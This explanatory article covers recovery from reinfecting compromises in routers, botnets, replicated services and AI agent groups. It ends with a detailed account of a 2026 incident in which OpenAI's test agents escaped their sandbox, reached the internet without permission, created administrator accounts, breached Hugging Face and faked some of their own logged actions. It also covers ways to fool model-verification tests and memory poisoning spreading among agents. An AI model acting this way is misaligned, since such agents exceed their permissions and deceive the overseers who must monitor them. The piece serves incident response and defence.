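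Customers of a closed model do not have its weights, but they can get the reference answers from the official service. *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's endpoint with the official one by testing the limits of the model's knowledge. In simulations, this method detected substitution 95 per cent of the time when as few as 15 per cent of requests went to another model.

Karvonen and colleagues showed that an attacker can defeat a simpler test, based on how predictable the text is on average, by adjusting the temperature until the average matches. Their own test withstood this attack. It can also run without a shared seed if the verifier sets the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose its top-scoring token. But an attacker could then serve the right model when the temperature is zero and a different model at other temperatures.

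Karvonen and colleagues also describe a faster version that needs only two tokens to detect weights cut to 4 bits. The endpoint sends a compressed record of the model's internal activity along with each answer. The record shows that someone ran the right model on the text, but not that the model generated it. An attacker could produce an answer another way, run the right model over it and send a correct record.

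None of these tests can rule out a rare diversion. If an attacker diverts one request in 1,000 at random, 200 test requests have only an 18 per cent chance of including a diverted one. If the attacker diverts only one customer's requests, tests from other accounts will miss the diversion. Testers should therefore use ordinary user accounts and realistic requests, and record tool calls as well as text. The tests will also miss a backdoor in the reference weights, because the endpoint and the reference copy will then behave alike.

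### Attestation of AI processors

Some AI processors, including Nvidia's H100, can sign measurements of their own firmware and settings for another machine to check, but these measurements do not identify the model. To cover the weights, trusted software on the host has to hash them during loading and add the hash to the host's own signed evidence. Unlike an output test, this check does not depend on a sample of answers.

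The verifier also has to know that the attested machine is the one answering users. Otherwise an attacker could forward the verifier's challenge to a genuine server and send users' requests elsewhere. To prevent this, the signed evidence can include the public key the server uses for its encrypted connections. Users can then check that their connection ends at that server.

A Ray cluster with an open job interface could pass attestation, and so could a firewall with an unpatched flaw. A model with a backdoor could also pass if its hash was on the approved list. Someone with physical access to the server may also be able to extract the key that signs the attestation evidence. A customer who rents an endpoint depends on the provider for this evidence, and without it can only test the model's answers.

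## Cleaning devices or agents that can reinfect one another

An infected device can reinfect one that has already been cleaned. Suppose a company has one router in its office and another in its warehouse, and both carry malware that searches for other devices to infect. A technician cleans the office router on Monday, and the warehouse router reinfects it that night. On Tuesday the technician cleans the warehouse router, and the office router reinfects it. Each cleaning removed the malware from one router while the other was still infected, so the company was never free of the malware.

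### How quickly Mirai returns

Restarting a device removes Mirai from its memory but leaves the open login service and default password that let the malware in. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) infected seven devices in a laboratory, restarted them and reconnected them to the internet, three times each. The last column below shows how much of the day each device would be infected if its owner restarted it once a day.

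| Device | Average time to reinfection | Share of the day infected |
|---|---|---|
| Router | 1 min 50 s | 99.9% |
| Satellite TV receiver | 5 min 35 s | 99.6% |
| Network storage, unit 1 | 14 min 35 s | 99.0% |
| Printer | 19 min | 98.7% |
| Network storage, unit 3 | 37 min 47 s | 97.4% |
| Network storage, unit 2 | 47 min 9 s | 96.7% |
| IP camera | None within 48 hours | Not calculated |

The camera escaped by luck, because it refused all logins for 30 minutes after a wrong password, and infected machines elsewhere tried to log in so often that it kept locking them out. Restarting the other six devices helped only if the owner changed the password or blocked access from the internet within minutes.

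### The simplest epidemic model

Let *i* be the share of devices that are infected. Each infected device would infect *b* others per day if all the others were clean and vulnerable, and defenders clean a share *c* of the infected devices per day. Then

daily change in *i* = *b* × *i* × (1 − *i*) − *c* × *i*.

The infected share stops changing when new infections equal cleanings, which happens at

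*i* = 1 − *c*/*b*

if *b* is greater than *c*. Otherwise the infection dies out.

With *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.2, the infected share settles at 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 60 per cent. In a network of 1,000 devices, the defenders would clean 120 devices a day while the malware infected another 120. Counting only the cleanings would suggest steady progress, even though 600 devices would still be infected at any time.

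The result changes if each cleaning also fixes the vulnerability, because a cleaned device can't be infected again. Starting from 600 infected and 400 vulnerable devices, the number infected would halve in about six and a half days and fall below 10 after about 26 days. The malware would still infect all but about 36 of the 400 vulnerable devices at some point.

Defenders can also close the hole on some devices in advance. The table compares these choices, with *b* at 0.5 throughout.

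| What the defenders do | Infected share in the long run |
|---|---|
| Clean 20% of infected devices a day and leave the hole open | 60% |
| Clean 40% a day and leave the hole open | 20% |
| Clean 50% a day and leave the hole open | 0%, but slowly |
| Clean 20% a day, with the hole already closed on 30% of all devices | 30% |
| Clean 20% a day, with the hole already closed on 60% of all devices | 0% |
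| Clean 20% a day and close the hole each time | 0% |

The model assumes that every device can reach every other equally easily and that no infection arrives from outside. The second assumption fails for a home router facing the internet, because infected devices outside the owner's control can reinfect it. The owner's only dependable way to prevent this is to close the security hole that lets the infection in.

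### Few customers were reinfected

The laboratory times suggest that almost every customer who only restarted a device would soon have Mirai again, but Çetin and colleagues found otherwise when they followed customers of a European internet provider. They randomly assigned infected customers to receive no notice, an email, or a quarantine that blocked all but 41 websites and displayed cleaning instructions.

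| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Email | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |

To count as clean, a customer also had to stay out of the infection data for another 21 days. The email made no measurable difference. Of 97 other customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier, only five showed signs of Mirai again in the next five months.

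Some customers had done more than restart a device. Of 60 who remembered reading the notice, 22 had disconnected a device and 22 had changed a password. But responses to the notice can't explain why most customers who didn't receive one also stayed clean. Some of them may have switched the device off for good or moved it behind a router that blocked incoming connections. Çetin and colleagues considered several explanations and found none satisfactory.

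In terms of the model, something lowered *b* on most of these connections. The laboratory times apply to a vulnerable device that anyone on the internet can reach, and many home devices may not stay that exposed for long. An owner who doesn't know how exposed a device is should still assume the faster time.

### The VPNFilter reboot request

In May 2018 the FBI recommended that all owners of small office and home routers restart them, because malware called VPNFilter had infected more than 500,000 routers in at least 54 countries (Morris, 2018, *FBI Says You Should Reboot Your Home Office Router*). *Router Vulnerability and the VPNFilter Botnet* (Schneier on Security) pointed out that the malware could survive a restart.

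The request made sense because VPNFilter worked in stages. According to the Justice Department, a restart cleared the second stage, which did the spying and the damage, but the first stage survived and could fetch the second again. The FBI had obtained a court order to seize an internet domain that the first stage contacted for instructions. After a restart, an infected router would contact the FBI's server, revealing the router's address. Internet providers could then warn the owner.

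The restart left the first stage and the original vulnerabilities in place. Trend Micro, working with the Shadowserver Foundation, found routers still compromised two years later. The attackers also built Cyclops Blink, which appeared as early as June 2019 and targeted WatchGuard and ASUS devices. The Justice Department describes it as VPNFilter's apparent successor.

### The KV-botnet operation and the attempted return

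Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon used the KV-botnet to hide where their attacks came from. The botnet consisted mostly of Cisco and NetGear routers that no longer received security updates. In December 2023 the FBI deleted the malware from hundreds of infected routers in the United States and blocked their communication with the botnet's controllers, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*.

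KV malware ran only in memory, so restarting a router removed it. A restart also removed the blocks the FBI had put in place during its operation, so the attackers could infect the router again. The FBI therefore urged owners to replace these routers.

The attackers tried to rebuild the botnet within days. *KV-botnet*, by Black Lotus Labs, the research group of the network operator Lumen, reports that between 8 and 11 December the attackers' server contacted 3,045 devices, including about a third of all NetGear ProSAFE firewalls then on the internet. Of the 3,045, 630 communicated with the attackers' malware server on more than one day that month. Black Lotus Labs calls this a reinfection rate of 20.69 per cent, but the measure is rough because contact does not prove that an infection succeeded.

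The attackers had started backup servers around 5 December, a day before a judge signed the first warrant. Lumen blocked traffic to those servers on 8 January 2024. Black Lotus Labs then saw no new control servers and concluded that this part of the botnet was no longer effectively active. Blocking the servers probably mattered as much as cleaning the routers, since most routers were still vulnerable.

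Another part of the botnet, called JDY, searched the internet for targets. It shrank from about 1,500 devices to 650 by mid-January 2024. In June 2026 Black Lotus Labs reported that it had grown to more than 1,500 again and had spread from two Cisco models to devices from several manufacturers. SecurityWeek had earlier reported that the company SecurityScorecard had found Volt Typhoon's botnet was back. The botnet it found may have been JDY, because Black Lotus Labs still describes the original KV part as largely defunct.

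### The PlugX removals

PlugX is malware that spies on Windows computers, and one version spreads through USB drives. That version still requested commands from an abandoned server, and the French security company Sekoia took control of the server's internet address. PlugX has a built-in command to delete itself, so whoever controlled the address could send that command to infected computers.

French authorities began using this command in 2024, and the FBI did the same in the United States under nine warrants, the last of which expired on 3 January 2025. The Justice Department announced that month that the FBI had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers. The command did not clean infected USB drives that were unplugged at the time, so plugging one in later could reinfect a computer. It also could not reach computers that were switched off or offline.

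### Operations in 2026

In April 2026 the Justice Department announced Operation Masquerade, an operation against a Russian military intelligence unit that had broken into TP-Link routers. The unit had changed the routers' settings for DNS, the system that translates website names into internet addresses. This let it send selected victims to fake login pages and collect their passwords. The FBI sent the routers commands that collected evidence, restored the DNS settings and blocked the attackers' original way in.

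A factory reset undoes this repair, and owners may well try one because it is common advice for a compromised router. The announcement of an earlier operation, against the Moobot botnet in January 2024, similarly warned that a factory reset restores the default administrator password and leaves the router open to reinfection unless the owner changes that password (copy kept by the National Security Archive). Repairing the routers also did not revoke any passwords the attackers had already collected.

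iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* says that the FBI patched thousands of routers, but MeriTalk reports that officials did not give a number. "Patched" is also misleading, since the Justice Department still told owners to install the latest firmware.

Other operations focused on the attackers' servers. The Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* describes action against the control servers of four botnets. Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026) reports that they contained more than three million devices in total. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) covers an operation against Sality, a botnet of infected computers. The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware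 Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) reports the removal of malware that criminals used to gain access that they sold to ransomware groups.

| Operation | What the authorities did | Size | Work that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad, March | Disrupted the control servers | More than 3 million devices | Closing the holes in the devices |
| Sality, August | Redirected infected computers' traffic to safe servers | Up to 1 million computers at its peak | Removing the malware from the computers |
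| Gootloader, November | Removed malware from servers and seized domains | Over 100 servers cleaned; at least 25,000 computers infected since 2018 | Finding and cleaning the other infected computers |

Sality shows that an infection may continue after the attacker loses control of it. The malware copies itself into programs and spreads when people share files. TechCentral.ie's *International effort shuts down long-running Sality botnet* quotes the security company CrowdStrike as saying that infections "regenerated continuously" without any effort by the operator. Redirecting the botnet's traffic prevents the operator from sending new commands, but infected computers can still spread the malware until someone cleans them. CrowdStrike's servers record which machines are still infected, and Shadowserver helps internet providers and national agencies find the owners.

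### The legal objection

Remote cleanups alter equipment owned by people who are not suspected of a crime. In the United States, the FBI carries out these cleanups under search warrants. Since 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has allowed one judge to authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts. Critics object that a warrant permits a search or a seizure, while changing a router's settings looks more like a repair. Owners usually learn about the cleanup afterwards, so they cannot refuse it or explain that the device controls something fragile.

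The Justice Department responds that a court approved each operation, the FBI tested its commands on the affected models, and owners can reverse the changes. These are real safeguards, but a laboratory test cannot cover every configuration in use. A US warrant also does not authorize the FBI under another country's law to alter devices there, so routers abroad may remain infected after those in the United States are cleaned.

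This objection affects how well a cleanup works. Small, temporary changes are easier to defend in court and less likely to break anything, but they often leave the vulnerability unpatched. An operation like the one against the KV-botnet raises *c* sharply for a few days and lowers *b* only until the owner restarts the router. A permanent firmware update would protect better against reinfection, but it would be more intrusive and could ruin some devices.

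### An attacker who moves between machines

An organisation that runs its own machines can restore them repeatedly without waiting for signs of an attack. The theory behind this comes from Rafail Ostrovsky and Moti Yung's *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (1991), which assumes that an attacker can move between machines and may eventually reach all of them, but can control only a limited share at once. Earlier work usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed set of machines.

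An attacker who moves between machines can defeat a protection that works against one who stays on a single machine. Suppose two servers each hold a number, and the two numbers add up to a secret, such as 3 and 4 for the secret 7. An attacker could steal the 3 in January, lose access, and steal the 4 from the other server in February.

The remedy is to keep changing the parts without changing the secret. Before February, the servers agree on a random number, say 5. One adds it and the other subtracts it, which changes their parts from 3 and 4 to 8 and −1. The sum is still 7, but an attacker who stole the 3 in January and the −1 in February gets a sum of 2, which doesn't reveal the secret. This works only if the servers erase the old parts and the attacker never controls both servers during the same period.

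### Scheduled recovery

In 2000, Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov presented a system that applies a similar idea to a service running on several machines. It restores each machine in turn, even if nobody has noticed a problem. The system can survive any number of compromises over its lifetime, as long as the attacker compromises fewer than a third of the machines within any one recovery window.

The one-third limit follows from counting replies. Suppose there are *n* machines and the attacker controls *f* of them. Those *f* may stay silent, so the service cannot wait for more than *n* − *f* replies. But the silent machines may be honest ones on a slow connection, in which case *f* of the replies that did arrive may be false. The honest replies then number *n* − 2*f*, and they outnumber the false ones only if

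*n* − 2*f* > *f*, or *n* > 3*f*.

Four machines can therefore tolerate one compromised machine, seven can tolerate two, and ten can tolerate three.

In Castro and Liskov's design, a protected timer restarts the machine during a recovery. The machine then checks its software, replaces the keys it uses to communicate, compares its data with the other machines' data, and fetches correct copies of anything that differs. Both this design and Lazarus, a system for small devices, need some hardware that the attacker cannot alter.

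Suppose ten machines recover in turn, one every hour, so the recovery window is about ten hours. An attacker who needs five hours to break into each machine can compromise at most three in that time, and the service keeps giving correct answers. The service could keep doing so through more than 1,700 break-ins in a year. If a break-in takes two hours, the attacker can compromise at least five machines within the window, and correct answers are no longer guaranteed.

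Scheduled recovery can therefore work even if the vulnerability remains unpatched, provided that exploiting it is slow. It would not have helped much against Mirai, which reinfected one router in under two minutes. Scheduled recovery also requires the machines to fail independently. If all ten run the same software with the same flaw, an attacker with a working exploit may be able to compromise them all in minutes.

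### Why a restored agent should not synchronise with its peers

Groups of AI agents often share a memory store or send each other messages, and saved text can spread through either. Suppose three purchasing agents share notes about suppliers, and all three have saved a false bank account number. The team restores one agent from a clean copy and reconnects it. If the synchronisation program keeps the newest version of each record, as many do, the restored agent receives the false number again within seconds because that number is newer than the clean copy. This happens even though the agent was restored correctly.

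Agents can also reinfect one another through messages, without shared memory. An unrepaired agent may answer a routine question with the false account number, and the restored agent may save the answer as a fact from a trusted colleague. Messages waiting in a queue during the repair can also arrive afterwards.

Before repairing any agent, the team should stop synchronisation and messages for the whole group. It should then repair the shared store and empty or inspect the queues. Each repaired agent can work alone or with other repaired agents. If the group is too important to stop completely, the team can run a repaired half and an unrepaired half, as long as the repaired half accepts nothing from the other. Giving the repaired half new credentials helps enforce this, because unrepaired agents then can't write to its store.

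Scheduled recovery is harder to apply to agents than to the machines in Castro and Liskov's system. Those machines are supposed to give identical answers, so a false one stands out. Agents may phrase the same correct answer differently, or make the same mistake. Agents that use the same model and harness may all follow the same malicious message, which would exceed the one-third limit on compromised members at once. Keeping the shared store on several machines protects its records from tampering, but if an agent submits a false record, every machine will store it.

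### What PropGuard tested

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PropGuard*, tested a system that traces an attack through a group of agents and repairs it at the source. It works in these steps:

1. It records each agent's replies, messages, memory and tool results in every round of work, and links each state to the states it influenced.
2. A small program estimates from the replies which states are most suspicious.
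3. A language model called the inspector starts from those states and follows the links to find how the attack spread.
4. Another model decides which of these states are harmful, and whether the cause was a message, a tool, a memory record or the agent itself.
5. PropGuard repairs the harmful states that no other harmful state led to, then replays the later work that depended on them.

Yan and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini agents connected in a chain, a tree, a star or at random, using five attack settings that covered malicious instructions, tool results and poisoned memory. Without a defence, the attacks compromised between 23.3 and 56.3 per cent of the agents. With PropGuard, they compromised between 5.0 and 21.0 per cent, and fewer than with any of the seven other defences in all 20 combinations of layout and attack. PropGuard's inspector had trained only on randomly connected groups,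 which suggests that it can work on layouts it has not seen.

Yan and colleagues also compared repair with pruning, which removes the suspicious parts of the group's work without correcting them. Each cell below shows the share of agents compromised, then the share of tasks on which the group resisted the attack.

| Attack on randomly connected agents | No defence | Pruning | Repair at the source and replay |
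|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions | 45.3% / 55.0% | 22.7% / 76.7% | 18.3% / 83.3% |
| Tool results | 48.3% / 51.7% | 10.3% / 86.7% | 7.3% / 96.7% |
| Poisoned memory | 45.7% / 53.3% | 11.3% / 85.0% | 7.7% / 93.3% |

Repair did better than pruning on both measures, probably because pruning also removes legitimate information that the agents need. But the inspector was trained on simulated attacks whose true paths the researchers knew, and real attacks may spread differently.

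PropGuard left some agents compromised in every setting, and Yan and colleagues did not test whether those agents later reinfected the others. In most of the tests, the group worked for three rounds before the repair, and the results describe its state straight afterwards. A longer test would be useful because, in the epidemic model with *b* at 0.5 and *c* at 0.2 per round, a group with 7.7 per cent of its agents compromised would pass 50 per cent after about 12 more rounds. Nobody has measured these rates for real groups of agents, so a team can't assume that a small number of compromised agents will stay small.

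## Returning to service and watching for renewed access

On 6 July 2026, OpenAI brought a rebuilt software service back online after its AI agents took over the old one during a test. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and minutes into 8 July (UTC) agents were using the rebuilt service to reach the internet without permission. OpenAI detected a problem eleven days later. By then the agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's account of the first repair lists several sound measures but mentions no conditions for reopening the service and no extra monitoring afterwards.

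### Conditions for reopening

A team should agree on its conditions before the repair is finished, because the pressure to reopen grows with every hour offline.

| Condition | Evidence that the system meets it | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The entry hole is closed | A tester repeats the original method from outside, and it fails | A new version number |
| All four routes of re-entry are closed | A written finding on surviving code, working credentials, open holes and connected systems | Removal of the known implant |
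| The system is clean | A rebuild record, comparison or attestation checked on a machine the attacker never controlled | The system's own scan |
| The credentials are new | Every old credential fails at every service that used to accept it | A list of newly issued credentials |
| The watch is running | A harmless test event raises an alarm that reaches a person | An installed monitoring tool |
| Someone accepts the remaining risk | A named person signs a dated list of what the team could not establish | A general agreement to reopen |

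If the team repeats the attacker's original method and it fails, that shows only that this method no longer works. An attacker who found one unknown flaw in a service may find another, so the team should also limit what the service could reach if someone took it over again. The team also needs stronger evidence that a device is clean when it has more reason to suspect a compromise. A negative scan is seldom enough for a device that was probably compromised.

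The person who signs off on returning a system to service needs to see the results and any gaps, such as an unknown date of entry, missing logs, or a chip that nobody could read. It helps if this person has no deadline that depends on the system's return. They should be able to shut the system down again without asking anyone. Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, a security training company, recommends naming a human owner for each AI agent and authorising shutdowns in advance.

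### Reopening in stages

A staged return limits the damage if the team has missed something. The purchasing agent that saved a false bank account number could return like this:

| Stage | What the agent may do | When it moves on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat old requests with test tools | The false account number does not appear, and every tool call has an explanation |
| 2 | Read live mail and draft payments for a person to send | A person has checked every draft for a full billing cycle |
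| 3 | Pay known suppliers up to a low limit | The bank's records match the agent's |
| 4 | Use its old permissions, except any it never needed | The watch continues |

A firewall can return to service in a similar way. The team first connects it with remote logins switched off, then admits a few VPN users, and then everyone. Restoring one permission at a time makes problems easier to trace, because the most likely cause is the most recent change.

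A lack of suspicious activity in the early stages is weak evidence that the system is clean. An attacker may see nothing worth taking until full permissions return, and a planted instruction about payments has no effect while the agent can only read mail. Restoring permissions in stages mainly limits the loss while other evidence accumulates.

### Four signs of a return

| Sign | What it suggests | A possible innocent cause |
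|---|---|---|
| Someone tries an old credential | The attacker has a copy and is still interested | A forgotten program that nobody updated |
| The system contacts a known attacker address | An implant or planted instruction has survived | The address now belongs to someone else |
| A restored file changes | Someone has write access again | An update or an administrator's edit |
| Someone uses a decoy secret | An intruder has read the place where the team left it | A security test, or a curious employee |

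To detect attempts to use revoked credentials, the team has to keep a record of those credentials so that it can identify in the log which one someone tried. A refused attempt is partly good news because it shows that the revocation worked. Activity from the attacker's known addresses is the least durable sign, since attackers change addresses easily.

A decoy secret is a password or key that looks real, opens nothing and raises an alarm when someone tries it. No legitimate program needs it, so false alarms should be rare. If the team puts a different decoy in each backup, settings file and memory store, the decoy that raises the alarm also shows where the intruder has been. Lee argues that AI agents in particular cannot easily tell decoys from valid credentials. He also writes that each early probe at Hugging Face was too weak a signal to escalate. After returning systems to service, the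 team should therefore lower its usual thresholds and look at weak signals together.

These signs should work for an AI attacker as well as a human one. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the techniques in the July incident as mundane and the autonomy as new. It is safer to collect the signs from the services an agent contacts than from the agent's own log, because the agent may have faked entries. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reviewed about 1,300 records of what OpenAI's agents did in July. In roughly 7 per cent of these, the agent had faked some of its own recorded actions, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see.

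### How long to watch

The length of the watch should depend on how often the attacker used their access before the repair. Suppose that an attacker who still has access appears at random times, on average once every *m* days, and that the defenders detect a share *v* of these visits. The chance that they detect nothing in *w* days is

e^(−*vw*/*m*).

To bring this down to 5 per cent, they have to watch for about 3*m*/*v* days. The table assumes that they detect every visit.

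| Average gap between visits | Chance of 90 quiet days although the attacker still has access | Watch needed to reduce the chance of silence to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Almost zero | 9 days |
| 30 days | 5% | 90 days |
| 150 days | 55% | 450 days |

If the defenders detect only half the visits, they have to watch for twice as long.

Tech Jack Solutions (2026), in an advisory on an unrelated incident, recommends watching for at least 90 days for logins from new places, from new devices or at unusual hours. A watch that long would have covered the Trivy attackers' return about 18 days after the first credential change, but not the attackers' return to the patched Cisco firewall after five to six months.

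The formula is only a guide, because the team may find just one or two gaps between visits, too few to estimate *m* well, and an attacker who notices the eviction may deliberately wait longer. A team can deal with this by watching intensively for the calculated period and permanently keeping the alarms that take little effort to monitor, such as those on revoked credentials and decoys. The team should also keep its logs for the whole period so it can search them again for newly published signs of compromise. If a hit is confirmed, the team restarts the checklist for that system.

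### The first repair at OpenAI

The service was JFrog's Artifactory, which supplied software packages to OpenAI's agents. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI gives the following history in its technical report.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | What the defenders saw or did |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags a scan of the internal network. Responders trace it to the test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
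| 5 July | After Artifactory fails under heavy use, responders find an unauthorised account, added plugins and changed settings. They take it offline, save its storage and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 5–6 July | They bring a rebuilt copy online, remove a shared credential from new workloads, block the vulnerable functions and restrict the requests agents can make |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
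| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and begin to exploit a different flaw. OpenAI does not detect it |
| 19 July | A tool flags unusual calls linked to Artifactory's internal roles at 12:03. Responders begin stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Responders remove the known footholds, block the test and cut outbound network access |

The repair of 5 and 6 July partly worked. OpenAI does not report that agents used the June flaw again, and their attempts to become administrators on 9 July failed. But they regained administrator access on 13 July through another flaw. By the checklist, OpenAI had closed the known flaw, replaced the software and withdrawn the shared credential.

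It also brought the rebuilt copy online less than five and a half hours after responders opened a security incident. That left little time to ask what else agents could do to a service in which they had just found a previously unknown flaw.

The most serious omission was probably new monitoring of Artifactory. It is missing from OpenAI's list of measures for 5 and 6 July and from the list in Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which he compiled from a talk by OpenAI staff. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security adviser Jake Williams calls this "nothing short of negligence", because the team already knew that agents were targeting the service. His criticism is fair as far as monitoring goes. OpenAI could not have patched a flaw it did not know about, but it could still have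 set an alarm for any connection from Artifactory to an unapproved address. Such an alarm might have sounded about three days before agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July.

Information from earlier warnings also failed to reach the right people. An internal team had seen disallowed internet access in late May, and the responders on 27 June knew that agents were communicating without permission. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response in early July did not recognize the significance of this communication. They may therefore have treated the break-in as a fault in one product, when it was the latest step in activity that had been going on for weeks.

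OpenAI also gave new agents the same kind of tasks, alongside the same service, so the pressure that had led earlier agents to misbehave remained. According to OpenAI, no model has ever correctly answered 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the earlier agents discussed with one another. Many of these unsolved tasks may be impossible, and an agent that cannot succeed honestly has a reason to look for another way.

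Most of the intrusions discussed so far involved outside attackers, but here the defender launched the attackers itself and could have limited their number. Wijk and colleagues report that the new runs included tens of thousands of agents. If one agent in 10,000 found a new way out, independently of the rest, a pilot with 100 agents would have a 1 per cent chance of a breakout, while a run with 30,000 would have a 95 per cent chance. A pilot without a breakout is therefore weak evidence that the full run will be safe, so the full run needs its own limits and monitoring.

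### Whether training carried the problem over

OpenAI says some of the agents active on 8 July came from an internal research model it had trained while the earlier, unintended access was open. Willison dates the start of that training to 11 June and writes that the model "can benefit" from messages left by earlier models. If the model learned anything from that access, the knowledge could be in its weights, and rebuilding Artifactory would not have removed it.

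OpenAI's report offers only indirect evidence that this happened. OpenAI reviewed the model's written reasoning from training and found that unauthorised probing of its surroundings became more common during one run, where the probing sometimes earned a reward. The company thinks the training also reinforced improvised communication between agents, and that this probably made the idea more obvious to them during the tests. This is a reasonable case for a learned habit, but it does not show that a particular fact or technique came from the weeks of open access, because OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained without that access. The impossible tasks could also have led agents to look for shortcuts without any such training.

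Wijk and Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, cannot settle the question either. Their review did not cover the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's investigation process or its planned repairs. Almost all the records they read date from 7 July or later. They published without having seen OpenAI's report, so their review does not confirm the report's account of the repair.

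A better test would be to take a version of the model saved before it first encountered the open access, train it further without that access, and compare it with the actual model in a closed copy of the environment. If both found new ways out equally often, the open access would probably not be the cause.

On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache, and used it to create new administrator credentials without needing an implant. The key dated from the break-in of 13 July, so the first repair could not have removed it, but the case shows why a team has to search storage for stolen secrets as well as malicious code.

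### Containment on 20 July and afterwards

The second response went much further. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used to communicate, and reimaged the machines they knew to be compromised. They also began completely rebuilding the affected cluster, its database and its storage. OpenAI later removed Artifactory from that research environment.

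Finding every copy of the model took longer. By 23 July, OpenAI had a report that all work with this family of models had stopped, and it locked down the weights. On 29 July, it found and shut down another version that was still running with little traffic, so anyone relying on the first report would have believed containment was complete six days too early. OpenAI had also stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it on 25 July, a sensible precaution while nobody knows what the model learned.

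OpenAI had many credentials to replace, because on 19 July agents had read 956 secrets from a cloud store, including some belonging to its own security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not say in its account whether it has replaced them all. The monitoring credentials matter most when watching for renewed access, because an intruder who holds them might be able to interfere with the alarms.

OpenAI now decides separately for each workload whether a model may run again under monitoring, review, and restrictions on its network access and prompts. It did not automatically clear even the lower-risk cybersecurity tests. It plans to use decoy alarms and automated checks that the controls still work. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company also plans to define who may approve a restoration, but it has not published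 a name or conditions.

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is plausible, but the company made the estimate after studying the incident, so it does not show how well the system would detect an unfamiliar one.

An outsider can check a little of the recovery. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) points to JFrog's public release notes, which list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. The notes show that JFrog has addressed those flaws for its customers, but they don't show the state of OpenAI's own network.

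### Hugging Face's recovery

Hugging Face began its recovery before it knew who the attacker was. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company closed the code paths used for the break-in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution. It also put stricter controls on what may run on its clusters. The intruders had spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company changed its alerting so that a serious alarm reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

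Lee writes that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images because responders could not tell scattered test code from real rootkits. That uncertainty is a good reason to rebuild without a full diagnosis. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) likewise credits immutable infrastructure, in which a team replaces machines instead of repairing them, and mass replacement of credentials. Lee co-wrote the post-mortem, so the two accounts are not independent.

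| Hugging Face's claim | What an outsider can check | What remains unpublished or private |
|---|---|---|
| It closed the code paths | A tester with permission can try the original method | Whether similar flaws remain |
| It rebuilt the compromised machines | Lee's figure, from a review that Hugging Face's team read | Which machines, and from which images |
| It replaced the credentials | OpenAI reports that Hugging Face had already replaced two that OpenAI found | The full list, and proof that each old one fails |
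| Its software supply chain was "verified clean" | Users can compare published packages with hashes they saved before the attack | The method, the reference copies and who did the checking |

The last claim matters most to other people, because an altered package could spread to everyone who installs it. OpenAI supports the claim in one respect, reporting that agents changed a private code repository at Hugging Face and proposed merging the change, but that nobody merged or released it. Matching hashes would be further evidence for older packages, but not for a package first published after the break-in, because there is no earlier copy to compare it with.

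The timing of Hugging Face's announcement that its supply chain was clean calls for some caution. It came three days after the last attacker action the company recorded and four days before OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident, so Hugging Face reached its conclusion without OpenAI's records. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. It includes only the actions that investigators "were able to recover", so the attacker may have taken more.

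The reports also differ on whether the attackers took users' data. Lee writes that, according to Hugging Face, they took none. OpenAI reports that an agent downloaded a private 731 MB file from a user's account. The file contained material for a cybersecurity test, and Hugging Face may have been using a narrower definition of user data. Even so, customers cannot tell from these statements which private files the agents opened. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts, which they can do without waiting for either company to publish more.
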